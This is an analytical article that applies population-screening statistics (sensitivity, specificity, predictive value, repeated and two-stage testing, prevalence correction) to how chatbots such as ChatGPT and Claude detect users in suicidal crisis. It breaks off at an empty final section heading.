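# What population screening theory implies for chatbot crisis detection at scale

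## What chatbots look for and how screening tests are judged

Crisis detection is the automatic identification of conversations or users that show signs of suicidal thoughts, plans or other acute danger. The companies behind general-purpose chatbots, including OpenAI (ChatGPT) and Anthropic (Claude), run it on users' conversations. After a positive result, or flag, the company may show the user a helpline number, have an employee read the conversation, or send a message to a friend. Medicine has long done something similar in population screening, which tests large numbers of people, most of them well, to find the few who have a disease. Epidemiologists have worked out how to judge such a test and when screening does more good than not screening. Much of that theory applies to chatbots, with some awkward differences.

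OpenAI began looking for signs of crisis in users' conversations only recently. When ChatGPT was already drawing some users into delusions or helping them plan a suicide, the company's investigators were searching for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation material, but not yet for self-harm or distress, according to Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) estimates that in any one week about 0.15% of users write something that openly indicates a possible plan or intention to kill themselves, and that 0.05% of all messages show open or veiled signs of suicidal thoughts or intent. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time, so 0.15% is about 1.2 million people a week.

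The number of users has grown since, but the estimated share has not been updated. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026), from February, reported more than 900 million weekly users and gave no new prevalence. In November Adam Fry, who runs OpenAI's consumer products, put the number at 1.2 billion, according to IT之家's *OpenAI ChatGPT最新数据* (2026), a Chinese news report. If the share were still 0.15%, that would mean 1.8 million people a week. This figure is only illustrative, because it applies a 2025 share to a 2026 user count, and newer users may differ from earlier ones. OpenAI warned that its estimates could change materially as its methods and users changed.

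### What happens after a flag

The mildest response is the chatbot's own reply. According to OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), the company has trained its models since early 2023 not to give self-harm instructions, to shift into supportive language and to direct people to help, through the 988 crisis line in the United States and Samaritans in Britain. This doesn't need a separate detector, because the language model picks up the distress while writing its answer, much as it picks up that a user writes in French. Classifiers, smaller programs that sort text into categories, then check the output and block replies that go against the training.

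Claude's helpline banner depends on its own classifier, which Anthropic described in December 2025 as a small AI model that scans active conversations on Claude.ai for moments when further resources could be useful. When it finds one, a banner offers a chat with a trained person, a helpline to call, or services in the user's country. ThroughLine, a company that keeps a verified network of helplines in more than 170 countries, supplies the listings. Claude continues the conversation, which makes the banner a lighter intervention than showing the same helpline number in place of the conversation. As of February 2026, Google's policy for Gemini was to redirect a prompt with a high probability of self-harm to crisis resources without continuing the conversation, according to *AI and Suicide Prevention* (Saltz and Leibowicz, 2026), a primer for the nonprofit Partnership on AI.

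A third response is to change which model answers. In September 2025 OpenAI announced in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025) that it would send messages with signs of acute distress to a reasoning model, which works through the context at length before it replies, whatever model the user had picked. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said in a statement reproduced by Willison (2025) that the switch was temporary and applied to single messages, and that ChatGPT would name the active model if asked. In December OpenAI removed the router, including the distress routing, for free users and subscribers to the cheap Go plan, who preferred the standard chat. Plus and Pro subscribers kept it. According to The Decoder, OpenAI justified the change by saying that the newer standard model scored better on safety tests.

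In human review, someone at the company reads messages that the user may have assumed nobody would read. At OpenAI, a small, specially trained team does this. It cannot keep up with the disturbing material among millions of messages, according to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help*. In August 2025, OpenAI said its reviewers might refer imminent threats to other people to the police, but that it was not referring self-harm cases, to respect users' privacy. Saltz and Leibowicz knew of no company that escalated self-harm cases to law enforcement or connected users directly with a human helper.

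The most intrusive response is to notify someone outside the company. OpenAI began with parents, who can receive notifications in limited high-risk situations if they link their account to a teenager's. It has since added eating disorders to the subjects that can trigger one. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes a feature, launched on May 7, that extends the idea to adults. A user names one adult in the settings, and that person has a week to accept. If the automated monitoring later detects talk of suicide that suggests a serious safety concern, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify the contact and suggests wording the user could use to get in touch first. Reviewers then look at the conversation, with a target of under one hour. If they share the concern, the contact receives a short message, without a transcript, saying that suicide came up in a worrying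 way and asking them to check in. According to OpenAI's *Trusted contacts in ChatGPT*, if a user has received no warning, no reviewer will see the conversation under this scheme and no message will go out.

Trusted Contact is a two-stage test, like a mammogram followed by a biopsy. Software flags possible crises, and human reviewers then check the flags. The reviewers can dismiss false alarms, but they cannot catch a crisis the software missed, because they never see it. The sensitivity of the whole system therefore cannot exceed that of the software, however good the reviewers are. The system also alerts nobody when a user has not named a contact.

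### Screening, diagnosis and requests for help

A screening test sorts people who have not complained of anything into those who need a closer look and those who do not. Diagnosis is that closer look, in which a clinician takes a history, examines the person and determines whether they have the condition. A doctor whom a patient approaches for help does what can be done with the knowledge available, but an organisation that screens people who asked for nothing has taken the initiative itself, and so owes them some evidence that screening leaves them better off on the whole.

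Crisis detection in a chatbot resembles screening in that it covers every user, whatever they opened the app for. But it relies only on what users volunteer, whereas clinicians who assess suicide risk ask questions. They often structure these questions with the Columbia Suicide Severity Rating Scale, a validated instrument that gives different providers a common language for severity. "Gatekeepers", members of the public trained in a method called Question, Persuade, Refer, also ask people directly whether they are thinking of hurting themselves and whether they have a plan. Some chatbot users have in effect already asked for help, since telling a chatbot that one wants to die is close to calling a helpline. Others are writing a novel or an essay on prevention, or are frightened for a brother. Perhaps the closest medical parallel is a doctor who treats a sore throat and notices a suspicious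 mole. Textbooks call this opportunistic case-finding and place it somewhere between screening and ordinary care.

The absence of a flag is weaker evidence than a negative screening test. A woman with a clear mammogram has been examined, whereas a user who spent the week on spreadsheets has not, so the lack of a flag is almost no evidence about her state of mind. Saltz and Leibowicz describe Goldberg and Huxley's model of the path to psychiatric care, in which people drop out at successive filters, which are recognition of the problem, disclosure, referral and access. A detector can work only after disclosure. It may still catch people whom clinics never see, because some who would hide suicidal thoughts from a professional, for fear of an involuntary hospital stay, may type them to a chatbot.

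The chatbot could also ask the user clarifying questions. One participant in the consultations behind the primer wondered whether chatbots might serve as gatekeepers in the sense above. When Anthropic tests Claude in longer conversations about suicide, it checks, among other things, whether Claude asks such questions. A classifier that flags a conversation, followed by a model that asks a plain question, would screen better than the classifier alone, at least with people willing to answer. Asking would also bring the product closer to clinical assessment, which neither company wants to claim it provides. Anthropic states in its protocol for these cases that Claude is not intended to provide diagnoses, and OpenAI describes Trusted Contact as no substitute for mental health care.

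How strictly screening standards should apply to a chatbot probably depends on how it responds. A kind and sensible answer to a message about suicide is close to what the user asked for, so it can be judged like any other reply to a request. Messaging a third party goes well beyond the request, so the burden of proof for screening programmes applies in full. The opt-in reduces that burden somewhat, because the user agreed to the possibility in advance, on a calmer day.

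### How a test is scored

Four quantities describe how a screening test performs, and all four can be calculated from one table. The figures here are invented and describe a middling test given to 10,000 people, 1,000 of whom have the condition.

| | Has the condition | Does not have it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 800 | 900 | 1,700 |
| Not flagged | 200 | 8,100 | 8,300 |
| Total | 1,000 | 9,000 | 10,000 |

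Prevalence is the share of people examined who have the condition, here 1,000 of 10,000, or 10%. Sensitivity is the share of true cases that the test flags, here 800 of 1,000, or 80%. The other 200 are missed crises. Specificity is the share of people without the condition whom the test does not flag, here 8,100 of 9,000, or 90%. The other 900 are false alarms. The positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of flags that are true cases, here 800 of 1,700, or about 47%.

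Sensitivity and specificity are each calculated within one column, so they need not change when the number of sick people does. PPV is calculated along a row, which combines both columns, so it depends on prevalence and falls steeply when the condition is rare. Engineers call sensitivity "recall" and PPV "precision." In a footnote to its October estimates, OpenAI acknowledged that useful recall means tolerating some false positives and compared the problem to testing for a disease that affects one person in 10,000.

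Accuracy, the share of all results that are right, is a poor guide to how useful a test is. The test in the table is right for about 8,900 people in 10,000, but a test that never flagged anybody would be right for about 9,000. If 0.05% of ChatGPT's messages contain signs of suicidal thoughts, a detector that never flagged anything would be right 99.95% of the time.

Counting flagged people can misstate prevalence. The test in the table flags 17% of people, although only 10% have the condition, because false alarms outnumber missed cases. The share flagged equals sensitivity times prevalence, plus the false-alarm rate (one minus specificity) times the share of people who are well. Suppose, for illustration, that a company measured prevalence by counting flags from a system with a specificity of 99.9%, which would be very good. That system would flag 0.1% of users even in a week when no user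 was suicidal, which is two thirds of the 0.15% that OpenAI reported. Missed cases would lower the count. OpenAI acknowledged that small differences in measurement can change the result substantially when events are this rare, but it did not report a margin of error or the sensitivity or specificity of the system behind the estimate. The 0.15% is therefore best treated as an order-of-magnitude estimate.

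Most of the scores that companies publish measure how often a model replies appropriately to test conversations, not how often its classifier detects a real crisis. OpenAI chose hard test conversations, so it says its error rates "are not representative of average production traffic". A model can reply well to every crisis in a test set while the classifier that runs alongside it misses half of the crises in real use, or the reverse. Common Sense Media's *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens* lists among the unknowns how often the system fails to alert parents when it should, which is the missed-crisis rate, or one minus sensitivity.

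### From a stated thought to a death

All of this requires a definition of "the condition", which for a chatbot could be any of several things. Saltz and Leibowicz describe the spectrum on which clinicians place suicidal risk: self-harm to relieve pain, with no wish to die; passive thoughts, such as wishing to be dead; active thoughts of killing oneself; and planning, intent, preparation, and an attempt. They stress that people move along it in both directions, sometimes within a single conversation.

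A crisis detector's sensitivity, specificity and PPV all depend on which target its makers chose. Suppose a man with no plan to kill himself types one night that he wishes he would not wake up, and a year later he is alive and reasonably well. A flag on his message is correct if the target is a stated suicidal thought, but it is a false alarm if the target is a plan, or a later attempt or death. If the target is present danger, whether the flag is correct is a matter of judgment, and two psychiatrists might well disagree.

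The targets also differ in how hard they are to verify. Anyone can verify a stated thought by reading the text, provided the writer means it and is writing about himself. The text often includes a plan too, but it does not reliably show present danger, which someone would have to establish by talking to the person. Verifying a later attempt requires months of follow-up, and verifying a death requires linking chat accounts to death records. Text-based detectors are therefore easy to test on the early targets but very hard to test on the late ones, which are the outcomes prevention is meant to avert.

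The gap between early and late targets is wide. The primer quotes Robert Litman, a co-founder of the first suicide prevention center, who estimated that three or four of every hundred people at high risk would die by suicide over the next couple of years. If judged by deaths, a system that identified the high-risk group perfectly would still be wrong about 96 or 97 of every hundred people it flagged. Clinicians' best predictor is past behaviour, above all an earlier attempt, and most AI systems have no access to that history.

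Most people who die by suicide deny any intent when asked, according to MindSite News' *Chatbot Safety* (2026), and some suicides are impulsive and come with little warning. A detector that caught every stated suicidal thought could therefore still miss a large share of the people who go on to die by suicide. The size of that share is hard to guess because the denials were answers to a question, often from a professional with the power to act on the reply, and people may write unprompted to a chatbot what they would not admit in a clinic.

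The companies differ in what they try to detect, and the differences are not always visible. OpenAI's figure for users counts explicit signs of planning or intent, while its figure for messages also counts implicit signs and thoughts without planning or intent. Trusted Contact targets something closer to present danger, which a reviewer must judge to be a "serious safety concern." Claude's banner has the broadest target. Anthropic's protocol covers users who may be expressing suicidal thoughts, users who want advice on helping someone else, and users working with fiction in which suicide or self-harm is a significant theme. Flagging a novelist who writes such fiction is therefore correct by Anthropic's definition, though it would be a false alarm by the ordinary meaning of a crisis. Anyone who compares Claude's flags with ChatGPT's alerts without accounting for their different targets will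 wrongly conclude that one detector is worse.

### Messages, conversations and users

What to count depends on whether a detector classifies messages, conversations, or users over some period such as a week. Claude's classifier scans conversations, while ChatGPT's distress routing worked message by message. Trusted Contact uses a conversation to reach a conclusion about a person.

OpenAI's two figures illustrate the problem. The share of users (0.15%) is three times the share of messages (0.05%), even though its target is narrower. The figures are consistent, because someone who mentions suicidal plans in two out of two hundred messages counts fully as a user but adds very little to the share of messages. Converting one figure to the other requires knowing how many messages such people send and how many of those are about suicide.

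A week is an arbitrary window too. If the same people make up the 0.15% every week, the share over a year is also 0.15%. If they are different people each week, the yearly share is 52 times as large, or 7.8%. The actual share is somewhere between these bounds, which are only an illustration and assume a fixed body of users. The difference matters for planning a response, because the first case is a small group in lasting trouble and the second is a much larger group in trouble for a week each.

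Error rates also depend on whether they are measured per message or per user. Suppose a detector wrongly flags one harmless message in 1,000, and a user sends 100 harmless messages in a week. If errors are independent, the user has about a 90.5% chance (0.999^100) of receiving no false flags that week. A specificity of 99.9% per message is therefore roughly 90% per user over the week. Real errors cluster among people who write crime fiction or use gallows humour, so a smaller share of users would be falsely flagged than in this hypothetical case, but those users would see the banner repeatedly.

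The advantage of larger units is context. A question that looks harmless alone can mean something else an hour after the user has described losing hope. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) addresses warning signs that show only over a long conversation or across several separate ones. For the second case, the company trained a model to write "safety summaries", which are short factual notes on earlier signs of danger. ChatGPT keeps these notes for a limited time and uses them only when a serious concern arises. In more than 4,000 evaluations, the notes scored 4.93 out of 5 for relevance and 4.34 for factual accuracy. The lower accuracy score deserves some attention because an error in a note can affect how ChatGPT interprets later conversations.

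Longer stretches of text are also harder to handle. In tests Anthropic published in December 2025, Claude Opus 4.5 replied appropriately to 98.6% of single messages with a clear risk, but in only 86% of multi-turn scenarios. These scores rate replies, and the scenarios varied in urgency, so the two figures are not strictly comparable. Still, a score on single messages is a poor basis for claims about whole conversations, and a weaker one for claims about people.

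### When clinicians disagree

Every entry in the table of 10,000 depends on knowing which people belong in the left-hand column. For many diseases, a biopsy or blood culture more or less settles this. No comparable test exists for suicidal danger in a piece of text, so developers rely on clinicians' opinions.

Those opinions diverge. Psychiatrists and psychologists reviewed more than 1,800 of ChatGPT's replies in serious mental health situations for OpenAI and agreed with each other on whether a reply was desirable 71 to 77% of the time. If the experts had found half of the replies undesirable (OpenAI does not give the proportion), they would have agreed about 50% of the time by chance, so 71 to 77% would cover only about 42 to 54% of the distance between chance and full agreement. OpenAI calls the reliability fair. The experts were also judging the quality of replies, not whether the user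 was in danger.

Five clinical experts independently labelled 200 segments of real conversation from a working mental health chatbot for suicide and crisis risk, and they disagreed substantially. When five versions of an automated detector labelled the same segments, their errors fell largely on the ones that had divided the clinicians. This disagreement only partly excuses the detector's errors. A label settled by a divided panel may be wrong, in which case some of the "errors" were correct. But a hard case can also have a true answer that both the panel and the detector missed, since the writer either was or was not in danger, even though the clinicians could not ask them.

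Some in the field doubt that such labels should exist. Saltz and Leibowicz report a debate over how far risk assessment is appropriate, because people labelled low-risk may soon act on thoughts they never voiced, and others carry a high-risk label into the mental health system after their acute distress has passed. A chatbot developer cannot entirely avoid labels, because the system must either show a banner or not, and that decision effectively labels the user.

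A published sensitivity of, say, 90% therefore means that the detector flagged 90% of what a particular panel, reading only text, agreed to call a crisis. A stricter panel would have produced a different number for the same software. This is hard to see in averages because almost everyone agrees on the clear cases at either end. The disputed cases in the middle are hints, dark jokes and stories that may or may not be about the person telling them, and a company has to decide where among them to start flagging.

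## Why most alarms are false when crises are rare

Even if clinicians agreed on every label and a detector misclassified only 1% of users in crisis and 1% of everyone else, most of its flags would be false alarms, because 1% of the users who aren't in crisis is more people than all the users who are. OpenAI made the same point by comparing detection to testing for a disease that affects one person in 10,000, where even a very accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. That rate matches the share of messages that OpenAI estimates show possible signs of psychosis or mania.

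### From sensitivity to PPV

Bayes' theorem converts sensitivity, the chance of a flag given a crisis, into PPV, the chance of a crisis given a flag. The users whom a detector flags correctly make up a share of all users equal to sensitivity × prevalence. Those whom it flags wrongly make up (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence). PPV is the correct flags divided by all flags:

PPV = (sensitivity × prevalence) ÷ (sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence))

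The invented test in the table of 10,000 people had a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90%. Its PPV was about 47% because 10% of those people had the condition. The same test would have a PPV of 7.5% if 1% had the condition, and 1.2% if 0.15% had it.

Bayes' theorem is easier to use with odds. A probability of 10% is the same as odds of 1 to 9. A flag multiplies the odds by the likelihood ratio, which is sensitivity ÷ (1 − specificity), or how many times more likely the detector is to flag someone in crisis than someone who is not. The invented test has a likelihood ratio of 0.8 ÷ 0.1, or 8, so odds of 1 to 9 become 8 to 9, the same 47% as before. A prevalence of 0.15% is odds of about 1 to 666, which become 8 to 666, or a probability of about 1.2%. *Base Rates and Bayes' Theorem*, a set of lecture slides (Vrieze, 2016), applies one test in two imaginary clinics. A positive result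 meant an 8% chance of having the disorder in the clinic where 1% of patients had it, and a 74% chance in the clinic where 25% did.

Psychologists studied this problem for suicide some seventy years ago. *Detection of Suicidal Patients* (Rosen, 1954) used suicide as an example of the limits on predicting any infrequent event. A year later, *Antecedent probability and the efficiency of psychometric signs, patterns, or cutting scores* (Meehl and Rosen, 1955) set a minimum standard for psychological tests. A test is efficient only if it leads to more correct decisions than relying on the base rate (their term for prevalence) alone. Meehl and Rosen complained that they could not apply this standard to most published tests because authors almost never reported base rates. According to *Equating Inverse Probabilities in Implicit Personality Judgments*, a later paper in *Psychological Science*,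 Meehl and Rosen also noticed colleagues treating a sign's sensitivity as its predictive accuracy.

Some tests classify fewer people correctly than calling everyone a non-case would. Vrieze gives the example of a scale from the MMPI, a long personality questionnaire, in a setting where 16% of people were cases. At one cut-off, the scale classified 74% of people correctly, while calling everyone a non-case would have been correct for 84%.

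A detector beats the base rate, the accuracy of flagging nobody, only if more than half of its flags are correct. This is because each correct flag turns a wrong decision into a right one, and each false alarm does the reverse. This standard treats a false alarm as being as bad as a missed crisis, which hardly anyone would accept for suicide, but half is still a convenient mark to measure detectors against.

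### A filter with 99% sensitivity and 99% specificity

The health technology company Verily has built a crisis filter that is nearly perfect on its own test. In *An AI-Based Behavioral Health Safety Filter and Dataset*, Nelson, Wong and colleagues (2025), most of them Verily employees with equity in the company, tested it on 1,800 messages generated by language models. Half were crises, split evenly among suicide, self-harm, abuse, neglect, psychosis, eating disorders, substance misuse, violence towards others and mixtures of these. The filter missed 9 of the 900 crises (a sensitivity of 0.990) and raised false alarms on 7 of the 900 other messages (a specificity of 0.992).

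Its PPV on that test was also 0.992, but only because half the messages were crises. Nelson and colleagues therefore projected the PPV at lower prevalences, down to 0.5%. They did the same with results from a second set of 794 messages about suicide and self-harm, taken from a safety dataset published by the chipmaker Nvidia. On these messages sensitivity was still 0.982, but specificity fell to 0.859. The last two rows of the table extend the calculation to OpenAI's two prevalence figures. These rows combine different sources and are only illustrations.

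| Prevalence | PPV at the error rates on Verily's messages | PPV at the error rates on Nvidia's messages |
|---|---|---|
| 50% (as in both tests) | 99.2% | 87.5% |
| 5% | 86.7% | 26.8% |
| 2% | 71.6% | 12.4% |
| 1% | 55.6% | 6.6% |
| 0.5% | 38.3% | 3.4% |
| 0.15% (ChatGPT users in a week) | about 16% | about 1% |
| 0.05% (ChatGPT messages) | about 6% | about 0.3% |

At 0.15% prevalence, 1,500 of every million users are in crisis. At the error rates measured on Verily's own messages, the filter would find 1,485 of them and also flag almost 8,000 people who are not. For 800 million users, that would be about 1.2 million correct flags and 6.4 million false alarms every week. At the specificity measured on Nvidia's messages, there would be about 113 million false alarms.

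These figures are rough. The specificity of 0.992 is based on seven errors, and its 95% confidence interval runs from 0.984 to 0.996, so at a prevalence of 0.15% the PPV could be between about 9% and 27%. The 16% estimate of PPV is also too high because the filter's error rates are per message, while the 0.15% is a share of users. But Verily's filter looks for more than suicidal intent, so some of its "false alarms" would be people describing abuse or psychosis, whom it is right to flag. Counting them as correct would raise the PPV.

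PPV also rises with prevalence in real conversations. *Beyond Simulations* (2026) reports that an automated judge was right in 6 of 11 flags on conversations with Ash, a mental health chatbot. Clinicians found suicidal or self-harm content in 1% of the conversations in that sample. General-purpose chatbots have far fewer crises per conversation than a product people open to talk about their mental health, so a detector that worked tolerably on Ash could still produce mostly false alarms on ChatGPT.

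A filter can have a relatively high PPV and still miss most crises. Nelson and colleagues also ran OpenAI's general-purpose moderation model on Verily's messages, and it raised only one false alarm. At 0.15% prevalence, its PPV would be about 39%, more than double that of Verily's filter. But it missed 523 of the 900 crises. Some of those misses occurred because it was not designed for several of the categories, but it also missed about a third of the messages about suicide. On Nvidia's messages, its specificity fell to 0.899 and its advantage in PPV disappeared.

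### Why simulated messages flatter a detector

About 91% of the crisis messages in Verily's set stated the danger outright. People in real crises often don't. *InvisibleBench* (2025), a set of tests for chatbots that support caregivers, compared how often four models recognised explicit statements, such as wanting to die, with how often they recognised hints, such as not knowing how much longer one can go on. On average the models caught 36.9% of the explicit statements and 13.8% of the hints. The models are now old and another language model did the scoring, so the levels matter less than the gap, which appeared in all four. If a detector had exactly those two rates, a test set with Verily's mix would put its sensitivity at about 35%, and an even mix would put it at about 25%. (This too is an illustration, because the two projects drew the line between explicit and indirect somewhat differently.)

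The 900 non-crisis messages in Verily's set matter even more than the crisis messages, because at low prevalence the PPV depends mainly on specificity. They were about appointments, insurance, lab results, diet, picking up medication and similar topics, none of which resembles a crisis much. The set had no category for a widow describing her grief, a student writing about Sylvia Plath, or someone who says that a spreadsheet makes him want to die. Two clinicians independently labelled the 1,800 messages and reached a kappa (a measure of agreement beyond chance) of 0.99. The five experts who labelled real conversations had disagreed substantially, which suggests that the simulated messages left out most of the cases that even experts find hard to label.

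Nelson and colleagues acknowledge that all the messages were simulated, in English and only one turn long, and that safety filters fail more often in longer exchanges. They conclude that even the best models will raise many false alarms where crises are rare, and that a person should check the flags.

Nvidia's messages have the opposite bias. Nelson and colleagues selected them from the category of suicide and self-harm, so the non-crisis messages among them were far closer to the subject than ordinary traffic is. A detector's specificity in use is an average over everything written by people who are not in crisis, weighted by how common each kind of text is. Suppose, with invented figures, that 1% of users who are not in crisis write about suicide in a given week, and that a detector wrongly flags 14.1% of them, as Verily's filter did with Nvidia's messages, but only one in 10,000 of the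 rest. Its overall specificity would be about 99.85%, much better than in either test. About 93% of its false alarms would fall on the 1% who had written about suicide without being in crisis.

A company could therefore have a much higher specificity than Verily's published figure and still repeatedly annoy a particular group of people. Measuring its overall specificity requires a random sample of real traffic, not just a set of billing questions or a set of messages about self-harm.

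### How specific a detector would have to be

For half of all flags to be correct, false alarms cannot outnumber correct flags. If 0.15% of users are in crisis and the detector catches 90% of them, it correctly flags 0.135% of users. It can then wrongly flag at most about 0.135% of the users who are not in crisis, or one in 740, which requires a specificity of about 99.87%. For messages, where prevalence is 0.05%, the required specificity is about 99.955%. For nine flags in ten to be correct at 0.15% prevalence, it is about 99.985%.

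Raising sensitivity hardly increases the share of alarms that are real crises (the PPV). With a specificity of 99.2%, going from 90% sensitivity to 100% would lift the PPV from about 14% to 16%. Halving the false-alarm rate to 0.4% instead would lift it to about 25%.

Small test sets cannot establish a specificity this high. When a test produces no errors in *n* trials, a rule of thumb puts the 95% upper bound on the true error rate at 3 ÷ *n*. If Verily's filter had raised no false alarms on its 900 non-crisis messages, the true rate could have been as high as 0.33%, more than twice the limit of 0.135%. Showing that a detector meets the limit would take more than 2,200 representative non-crisis cases with no false alarms, and many more if it raised a few.

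Likelihood ratios make it easier to compare text detectors with clinical prediction tools. In *The 'double whammy' of low prevalence in clinical risk prediction*, Fanshawe and Fazel (2021) calculated that at 1% prevalence a tool needs a likelihood ratio of 11 to reach a PPV of 10%, 33 to reach 25%, and 99 to reach 50%. They doubted that tools for predicting suicide could reach such ratios. At 0.15% prevalence, the same PPVs require ratios of about 74, 222 and 666. Verily's filter had a ratio of about 124 on Verily's own messages but only about 7 on Nvidia's.

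A ratio of 124 would be remarkably high for a tool that predicts suicide, but the filter's task is easier because it detects something a person has already written, whereas a clinical tool has to forecast what the person will do months later. Whether a low PPV makes such forecasts useless is a separate, disputed question, and the answer depends on what people do with the flags they receive.

### What a year of weekly checks adds up to

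Chatbots check the same people far more often than a mammography programme, which invites a woman every year or two. Suppose a detector has a specificity of 99.9% per user per week, which is better than the mark of 99.87%. If errors are independent, a user who is never in crisis has a 0.999^52, or about 95%, chance of going a year without a flag. About 5% of such users would therefore receive at least one false alarm in a year, which is about 40 million people among 800 million users. With a weekly specificity of 99.2%, the share would be about 34%.

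Weekly errors cluster on the same people, as errors on messages do, because a crime writer who is wrongly flagged in March is likely to be wrongly flagged again in April. The share of users wrongly flagged at least once in a year is therefore somewhere between 0.1%, if the detector flags the same users every week, and about 5%, if errors are independent from week to week. Clustering does not change the total number of false alarms, which is about 5 per 100 users per year in either case.

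The emergency-department study described below shows some of this clustering, where 824 positive questionnaires came from 614 patients. Some repeat positives would occur by chance, since people who visit more often have more opportunities to screen positive.

Repeated screening can also make a list of past flags much less accurate than a single week's flags. With a sensitivity of 90% and a prevalence of 0.15%, about 57% of the same detector's flags in any one week are correct. If the same people are in crisis all year and errors among the others are independent, a list of everyone flagged in the past twelve months will contain nearly all of the 0.15% in crisis and about 5% of everyone else, so only about 3% of the people on it are in crisis. If different people were in crisis each week, the list would be about as accurate as a single week's flags. An old flag is therefore much weaker evidence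 than a new one unless the people in crisis change over time, and no chatbot company has published how much they do.

### Adding a second test

Doctors deal with low PPVs by testing again. The odds after one positive result become the starting odds for the next test. Suppose that Verily's filter, at its best published error rates, passes its flags to reviewers who recognise 90% of true crises and dismiss 90% of false alarms. (The reviewers' figures are invented.) In a million users at 0.15% prevalence, the filter flags 1,485 people in crisis and about 7,990 others. The reviewers keep about 1,340 of the people in crisis and 800 of the others, so the PPV rises from 16% to about 63%. But they also dismiss almost 150 people whom the filter had correctly flagged, so the sensitivity of the whole process falls from 99% to 89%.

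The second stage also needs staff. Across 800 million users, the filter would produce about 7.6 million flags a week. If each flag took five minutes to read, which is a guess, the work would occupy nearly 16,000 people full-time. The Pulitzer Center describes OpenAI's review team as tiny, but the queue for OpenAI's opt-in Trusted Contact feature must be much shorter. A company that wanted human review for all users would have to raise the first stage's threshold until its staff could read every flag, and would miss more crises as a result.

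The calculation assumed that the two stages err independently. Vrieze warns that independent tests are rare and that combining correlated ones is tricky. A study of suicide screening in an emergency department shows how much correlation between tests can affect the results.

Goklish, Haroz and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Machine Learning Models and Screening to Enhance Suicide Risk Identification*, analysed 26,896 visits by adults to an Indian Health Service hospital in the American Southwest. Staff had given each patient a short questionnaire about suicidal thoughts and past attempts, and a statistical model estimated risk from the patient's medical records. The outcome, a suicide attempt or death within 90 days, followed 102 visits (0.4%). The researchers compared each tool alone with requiring both to be positive (testing in series) and with accepting a positive result from either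 (testing in parallel).

| What counts as a flag | Sensitivity | Specificity | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questionnaire positive | 17.8% | 97.0% | 2.2% |
| Model places the visit in the top 5% of risk | 42.9% | 95.5% | 3.5% |
| Both of these | 12.9% | 99.1% | 5.0% |
| Either of these | 47.8% | 93.4% | 2.7% |
| Questionnaire positive, or model places the visit in the top 25% | 79.5% | 74.2% | 1.2% |

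Requiring both more than doubled the questionnaire's PPV, to 5.0%, but 95 in 100 flags were still false and the process missed 87% of the visits that preceded an attempt or death. The estimates are imprecise because there were so few outcomes, and the interval for the PPV runs from 1.4% to 8.6%.

If the two tools' errors had been independent, requiring both to flag a visit would have given a PPV of about 18%. That figure comes from multiplying their likelihood ratios, about 6 for the questionnaire and 9.5 for the model, and applying the product to a prevalence of 0.4%. The actual PPV was only 5% because the tools tended to wrongly flag the same people. Of the visits not followed by an attempt or death, 0.9% had flags from both tools, about seven times the share expected from independent errors. One likely reason is that the model's inputs included earlier questionnaire results and recorded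 suicidal thoughts, so the two tools were partly based on the same evidence.

A reviewer who reads the same conversation as the software is in a similar position. A bleak joke that the software misclassifies as a crisis may mislead a tired employee too, because both have only the text. A second stage that obtains new information, such as the answer to a clarifying question, should therefore raise the PPV more than one that rereads the same conversation.

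Goklish and colleagues did not recommend testing in series, despite its better PPV. Only patients flagged by the model would have received the questionnaire, and they thought it ethically problematic to withhold it from the rest. They preferred to keep asking everyone and to use the model as a safety net for patients who screened negative or had not been asked, who accounted for 37% of all visits. Chatbots already do something like this when a model can offer a helpline in its own reply whether or not a separate classifier has flagged the conversation. Series testing makes more sense for intrusive responses, because a false alarm that leads to a message to someone's mother does more harm than one that leads to a helpline number.

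### Correcting a count of flags

All of these PPVs depend on OpenAI's prevalence estimate, but OpenAI's footnote indicates that this estimate also came from a system that flags conversations. Different classifiers give different estimates for the same text. In *aipsy-judge* (2026), three language models judged the same 3,000 items from chatbot tests. GPT-5 found a crisis in 10.7% of them, Gemini in 12.0% and Claude in 16.2%. All three models agreed on 93.2% of the items, yet a company using Claude would have reported a prevalence about 50% higher than one using GPT-5.

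Epidemiologists have a standard correction, which Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978. It takes the denominator of the PPV formula, which is the share flagged, and solves for the true prevalence:

true prevalence = (share flagged + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

The numerator of the Rogan-Gladen estimator removes the false alarms that would occur if nobody had the condition, and the denominator makes up for the missed cases. In *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026) applied it to a survey in East Africa in which 12 of 225 pregnant participants, or 5.3%, tested positive for HIV on a rapid test. An earlier validation study had estimated the test's sensitivity at 94.1% and its specificity at 96.9%. The corrected prevalence was 2.4%, less than half the raw figure. Its standard error was 3.7 percentage points,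 larger than the estimate, mostly because the validation study had included only 32 people without HIV.

The same correction could greatly lower or raise OpenAI's estimate. As an illustration, if the 0.15% is the raw share of users flagged, a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 99.9% would put the true prevalence at about 0.056%, or 445,000 people a week instead of 1.2 million. With a sensitivity of 50% and a specificity of 99.99%, it would be about 0.28%, or 2.2 million people.

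The formula also gives impossible results for some combinations of flag rate and specificity. At a specificity of 99.85%, false alarms would account for the whole 0.15%, and the corrected prevalence would be zero. At any lower specificity, the corrected prevalence would be negative, which Edwards and colleagues treat as a sign that the assumed error rates are wrong. So either OpenAI's measuring system has a specificity above 99.85% per user per week, or the company corrected its count or checked the flags some other way. Verily's filter alone could not have produced the figure, because at its published specificity it would flag 0.8% of users in a week even if none were in crisis.

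If the true prevalence were 0.056%, the 16% PPV of Verily's filter would drop to about 6%. A company can measure PPV directly, without knowing the sensitivity, specificity or prevalence, by having clinicians read a random sample of flagged conversations and count the true cases. A sample of a thousand would estimate the PPV to within about three percentage points, ignoring disagreements among the clinicians. Measuring prevalence takes more work, because the clinicians must also read a large random sample of conversations that the detector did not flag.

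### When the target is death

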